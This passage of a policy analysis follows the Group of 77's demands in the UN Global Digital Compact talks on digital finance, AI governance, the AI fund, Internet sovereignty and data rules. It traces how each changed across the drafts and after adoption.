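The African figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When a network first reaches a village, everyone there who does not immediately subscribe becomes a non-user within reach of a network. The number of such non-users can therefore rise even while more people go online. The figures also do not show that public networks would have attracted more users.

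Globally, most people who do not use mobile Internet already have a network nearby, so they are more likely to be offline because of the price, the lack of a phone or the lack of skills. Blended finance is a poor tool for reaching people who cannot pay, because investors earn least from them. The Compact's chapter on skills addresses part of the problem, but the Compact no longer included the price goal, which would have addressed another part.

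The Group did not make the Compact its main venue for arguing about money. In his speech of 16 April, during the talks on the main Pact, Ayebare raised the shortfall in SDG financing, debt and the reform of the international financial institutions. In the Pact, governments agreed to "significantly increase" the resources of the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, with contributions from new and existing donors. That commitment is firmer than anything on money in the Compact, but the fund pays for all kinds of development, and governments did not reserve any of the increase for digital projects.

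### Monitoring what donors provide

The adopted Compact does not require anyone to track what donors provide. The zero draft came somewhat closer. It called for "benchmarking" of digital aid, which could have meant comparing donors with a common standard, much as the UN has long compared their total aid with 0.7 percent of national income. It also asked the Secretary-General to set up an online portal where governments would report voluntarily each year. Rev. 1 removed the benchmarking, the portal and the provision for reporting on financial pledges.

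The co-facilitators reduced the rest of the follow-up more gradually. The zero draft provided for a high-level review every two years, but the adopted text provides for only one, in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027. That review will be based on a progress report by the Secretary-General, who was also to draw up an "implementation map" of what UN bodies and others contribute. Until Rev. 3, the map was also supposed to identify possible "time-bound targets", but the adopted text omits them.

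The Secretary-General could include aid figures in the map or the progress report, since nothing in the text forbids it. But governments did commit to survey digital inclusion in their own countries and break down the results by income, sex, age and other characteristics. The Compact should therefore produce much better information about who lacks digital skills than about who is paying for training.

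### The WSIS review and the number of people offline

Governments returned to financing in the 20-year review of WSIS, which the General Assembly concluded in December 2025. The outcome provides for an internal UN task force to examine gaps in financing for digital development and recommend improvements. Developing countries can use the task force to press for more support, but it cannot provide funding itself.

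The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, estimates that the number of people offline fell from 2.3 billion in 2024, when governments adopted the Compact, to 2.2 billion in 2025. Paragraph 11(b) of the Compact gives a figure of 2.6 billion, but the agency has since lowered its estimate for 2024. Most of the difference between the Compact's figure and the 2025 estimate therefore comes from better data. On these rounded figures, the number fell by about 100 million in a year. At that pace, connecting everyone would take roughly two decades, well past the Compact's 2030 deadline.

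## What did the Group want on governing AI, data and the Internet, and what did it get?

The Group wanted developing countries to receive AI technology, as well as broadband and training, and to help make the rules on AI. In the G77 statement of 12 February, Kwoba called for "the full and equal participation of all countries" in decisions on the international governance of AI. He wanted any global framework to reflect developing countries' needs and the UN's "leading role". He said training and technology transfer on favourable terms were vital to achieving this.

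In practice, by asking for the UN to take a leading role, the Group was asking for its members to have a say. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 UN report which found that 118 countries took part in none of the major initiatives on governing AI, while seven countries, all developed, took part in every one.

On 5 April the Group added that it wanted the Compact to take into account the effect of AI and other new technologies on "labor and employment".

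### The placeholder and the two AI resolutions

The co-facilitators left the section on AI in their February outline as a "placeholder pending ongoing discussions". In the G77 statement of 29 February, Ikondere asked them why. He argued that other talks, including those on a General Assembly resolution about AI, were "preliminary attempts to start discussions" and should not "preempt" the Compact.

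The United States initiated that resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March as resolution 78/265. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors. The Group had reason to worry about the timing, because if governments had treated the resolution as the UN's settled position on AI, any delegation could have opposed a proposal in the Compact by saying the matter was closed.

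This did not happen. The zero draft, which appeared eleven days after the resolution, had a full chapter on AI. The chapter used the resolution's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but it proposed a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and a fund, none of which the resolution had created. The timing suggests that the co-facilitators had been waiting for the resolution, so they might have filled in the placeholder even if the Group had not complained.

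China then sponsored its own resolution on AI capacity-building, as Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/311 on 1 July, between Rev. 2 and Rev. 3. It was much closer to the Group's agenda than the American resolution because it dealt mainly with help for developing countries.

### How the AI chapter changed

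| Subject | Zero draft, April | Rev. 2, June | Rev. 3, July | Adopted text, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN's role in governing AI | "central" | "critical" | "important" | "important" |
| Membership of the scientific panel | Not specified | Geographically balanced | Geographically balanced | Geographically balanced |
| Participants in the dialogue | Experts, including staff of AI safety institutes | Member states, with input from others | Governments and all relevant stakeholders | Governments and all relevant stakeholders |
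| Money for AI | Fund with a target of $100 million | Fund without a figure | "innovative financing options" | "innovative voluntary financing options" |

In February, Ikondere had spoken of the UN's "vital leading role". None of these four texts calls the UN's role "leading". Rev. 1 may have come closest to the Group's wording, since Digital Watch reports that Rev. 2 replaced "vital" and "indispensable" with "critical".

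The UN's role declined less than the change from "central" to "important" suggests, because the co-facilitators also broadened it. The zero draft gave the UN a central role only in "supporting" the governance of AI. Rev. 3 and paragraph 54 of the adopted text give it an important role in "shaping, enabling and supporting" that governance.

The Group did better on equal participation. The zero draft's promise of "equitable and inclusive approaches" to AI was vague. Rev. 2 called for "the full and equal representation of all countries, especially developing countries", which is very close to Kwoba's wording, and Rev. 3 kept the phrase.

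The requirement of geographical balance applies the same idea to the panel's experts. A balanced panel may know less about the largest AI models, because a few countries employ most of the people who build them. But the panel was also supposed to assess how AI affects development, and specialists from a few rich countries are not obviously the best judges of that.

The dialogue proposed in the zero draft did not suit the Group well. It would have brought together experts from companies, universities and civil society with representatives of "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices". AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models for dangers, and in April 2024 only a handful of mostly rich countries had one. Rev. 1 replaced the dialogue with an "International Contact Group". Rev. 2 restored the dialogue, but as a meeting of member states to which others would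 contribute "inputs".

Rev. 2 was therefore the most favourable draft for the Group, which wanted governments in charge. In Rev. 3 the co-facilitators added "all relevant stakeholders" alongside governments and dropped the word "annual". The Group broke silence on that draft, possibly in part over this passage, but the reference to other stakeholders stayed in the text.

The Group's request about jobs probably succeeded. The zero draft mentioned training for workers whose jobs were being automated, but its AI chapter did not discuss employment. By Rev. 2 the chapter included efforts to address harm to "labour and employment", the same pair of words the Group had used in April. Trade unions and many governments shared this worry, so the Group was probably not the only one asking.

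### Capacity-building without technology transfer

In the AI chapter, governments encouraged partnerships to provide training and to increase access to "open AI models and systems, open training data and compute" (computing power). They also promised to use existing UN programmes to build skills in high-performance computing in developing countries. The Group had asked for technology transfer in connection with AI in all three of its statements between February and April, but the phrase does not appear in the AI chapter of the zero draft, Rev. 2, Rev. 3 or the adopted text.

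The omission of technology transfer matters less than one might expect. Anyone can download and adapt an open model, so a university in Kampala can obtain one without negotiating a licence. This is technology transfer in the ordinary sense, on better terms than "mutually agreed" ones. Principle 8(l), which applies to the whole Compact, does mention technology transfer.

Still, access to open models depends on companies continuing to release them, and a model is of little use without the computers to run it. Computing power is the expensive part, and the Compact's only provisions on it are encouragement and a promise to promote cooperation on "affordable compute resources".

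### New bodies and the UN's shortage of cash

On 5 April the Group called the zero draft's AI proposals, which included a new panel, a new dialogue and a new fund, "a good basis". But in the same statement it warned against unnecessary new bodies at a time when the UN was short of cash.

The two positions are compatible if AI was a gap in the UN's existing arrangements. No UN body gave all governments regular scientific advice on AI, and the 118 countries that belonged to no major initiative had nowhere else to discuss it. The fund was supposed to rely on voluntary contributions rather than the regular budget. The Group was more suspicious of the mechanisms for following up the Compact, which it said would "require further examination". In February Kwoba had already objected to the idea that the Compact needed new review mechanisms, though he conceded that one might be useful if governments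 agreed to it.

Negotiators can call proposals "a good basis" while committing themselves to very little, so the Group may have meant that it was willing to start from these proposals and change them.

The Group had also hoped for ideas from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group formed in October 2023 whose members served in a personal capacity. In February Ikondere suggested that the body's final report could inform the Compact. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) came out on 19 September, three days before the summit and too late to change the text.

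The delay made little difference, because the body and the co-facilitators had been considering similar proposals. The Secretary-General's remarks on the report list a scientific panel, a global dialogue, a global fund and a network for building AI expertise among its recommendations. The first three had been in the zero draft since April.

### The panel and the dialogue after the summit

The Compact left the design of the panel and the dialogue to later negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led in 2025. In a statement delivered by Iraq on 17 January, the Group said it wanted the dialogue to combine inclusive participation with "a strong intergovernmental foundation", and wanted that principle to determine the format, the location and who could attend. The Group dwelt on the lack of infrastructure and skills in developing countries but did not mention technology transfer or a fund.

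The General Assembly created both bodies by a resolution in August 2025. According to Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus*, the dialogue meets for two days every year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and its agenda includes capacity-building in developing countries. The resolution restored the yearly meeting that the co-facilitators had dropped in Rev. 3. Companies, universities and civil society take part alongside governments, as the Compact provides. Mills reports that the panel has 40 members, whose three-year term began on 12 February 2026.

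The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations. The UN has 193 members, so about 30 at most were absent, and at least 88 or so of the 118 countries that had been outside every major initiative must have attended. By this measure the Group got the participation it had asked for, though attending a two-day meeting is very different from making decisions.

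In the Group's statement to the meeting, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It welcomed the panel's preliminary report, which it said confirmed that computing power, data and expertise remained highly concentrated. The Group asked for money, permanent support for institutions such as universities and regulators, a dialogue that leads to practical partnerships, and better coordination within the UN.

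The Group's list again included technology transfer, this time without the "favorable terms" of 2024 or the caveats. The Group also described the UN as "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI and wanted member states at its centre. China, which shares in the Group's positions, was meanwhile building another forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Mills reports that it began work that same month with 29 signatory countries.

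### The fate of the AI fund

The fund in the zero draft was to start in 2025 with a target of $100 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. It would have paid for data sets, training and the computing power to run existing models on local data. The Group did not ask for such a fund in its February or April statements, though the fund was among the proposals it called a good basis.

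Rev. 2 omitted the figure. Rev. 3 omitted the fund itself and only invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options for the Assembly to consider. The final version is slightly stronger. In paragraph 63, which the United Nations' *Objective 5.9* reproduces, governments "request" these options, and the Secretary-General is to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a "Global Fund on AI". But the options must also be "voluntary" and complement the UN's existing funds.

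This paragraph must date from Rev. 4, since the only later changes concerned other subjects. The fund therefore reappeared after the July objections, in which the Group took part. The additions look like a compromise between governments that wanted a fund and others that did not want to pay for one, but no published account shows who proposed them. The United States may well have been among those unwilling to pay, since it called new funds premature in a confidential paper.

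The Secretary-General responded in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, ten to thirty times the target in the zero draft. Over two to four years, the money would help the least prepared countries acquire a minimum of skills, data, models and computing power, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members had no such strategy, including 84 percent of the least developed countries.

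Under one proposed option, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of transactions. The report compares the idea to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. However, governments can make passengers pay a ticket charge, whereas a technology company could leave a voluntary scheme at any time. The other options include issuing bonds backed by donors' future payments and cancelling debt in return for spending on AI.

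The report also weakens the case for the Compact's emphasis on investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". It found that returns in the least prepared countries are often too low to attract enough private investment, and that companies' support for AI there is "extremely low to non-existent". Its proposals for those countries rely on grants, paid for mainly by governments and philanthropists.

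Governments had still not set up the fund seven months later. In February 2026 the Secretary-General called for it at a summit in New Delhi, with a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). He also announced there that member states had responded to his call for a network to exchange expertise on AI capacity-building (South Asian Herald, 2026).

The UN's tracker for paragraph 63 lists one milestone, the submission of the report, and marks it "Completed". In July 2026 the Group was still asking governments to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation. It had adopted the Compact's phrase, including the word "voluntary", and did not ask for a fund by name.

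### Internet governance and sovereignty

The Group wanted states to have more authority over the Internet than the Compact gives them. On 12 February Kwoba called for the Compact to reaffirm "the sovereign right of States to determine their national rules for Internet usage". He also wanted the Internet to be governed in a global setting backed by the UN. Chatham House attributes principles of this kind, including strict sovereignty and non-interference, to China's work with the Group. But Kwoba accepted a multi-stakeholder approach, in which companies, technical bodies and civil society share in governance, as long as each kept to its own role.

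The February outline did not mention Internet governance, and the Group asked for it to be included. The zero draft covered it, but in multi-stakeholder terms. Rev. 2 reaffirmed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches", which gave governance by states equal weight. Rev. 3 dropped the word "multilateral", and paragraph 27 of the adopted text describes Internet governance as "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Paragraph 28 recognises the Internet Governance Forum as the primary platform for discussing it. Two months later, most of the Group voted against repeating that description of the Forum.

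The Group did make a small gain in paragraph 27, which says that Internet governance should follow the WSIS outcomes, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". At Tunis in 2005, governments used that term for working out international Internet policy among themselves on an equal footing, and developing countries have long cited it to argue for a larger role for states.

The Compact does not affirm a sovereign right to set national Internet rules. The closest wording is in the chapter on follow-up, where governments promise to carry out the Compact while "respecting national policies and priorities". That phrase was in the zero draft, was missing from the same sentence in Rev. 2 and returned in Rev. 3. It gives a government some basis for following its own policies, but it is not specific to the Internet.

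### Data rules and the working group

On 29 February, Ikondere called for "international rules on inclusive data governance and data protection" that reflected the interests of all countries. The Group also wanted data to flow across borders in ways that helped development and did not strengthen monopolies. The co-facilitators came closest to the Group's position in Rev. 1, under which the General Assembly would have begun work on a "framework for international data governance" within a year. In Rev. 2 they postponed the start and replaced the framework with looser "arrangements".

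Rev. 3 gave data governance to a working group of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that meets in Geneva, and paragraph 48 of the adopted Compact kept this arrangement. The working group can recommend principles but cannot make rules. Rev. 3 also reduced the UN's "key role" in coordinating data governance to "a role" in capacity-building. Perhaps in return, the Group got a small addition on cross-border data. It had asked in April for "mutually beneficial" flows, and Rev. 3 said data should flow "to mutual benefit".

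Half of the working group's 54 members are states, and half come from business, universities, civil society and technical bodies. Counting China, 17 of the 27 states listed in Digital Watch's *UN CSTD WG on data governance* belong to the Group. That is a clear majority of the states but less than a third of all members, and the working group proceeds by consensus anyway.

The United States used its seat on the working group to oppose the universal principles for data governance that the Group had asked for. At the first meeting, in May 2025, it argued that states should govern data nationally and that the working group should share information and build capacity instead. It based this on state sovereignty, the principle the Group had invoked for the Internet. The United States also opposed mentioning the SDGs in the terms of reference. Members avoided the dispute by referring to paragraph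 48 without repeating any of its wording.

The working group had planned its sixth meeting for April 2026 but was still preparing its progress report at its seventh in September, according to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026). It scheduled an eighth for 4 and 5 November. The report is due during the Assembly session that runs until September 2027, so the group has not missed its deadline. If members cannot agree on a point by then, the chair will record the disagreement in a note.
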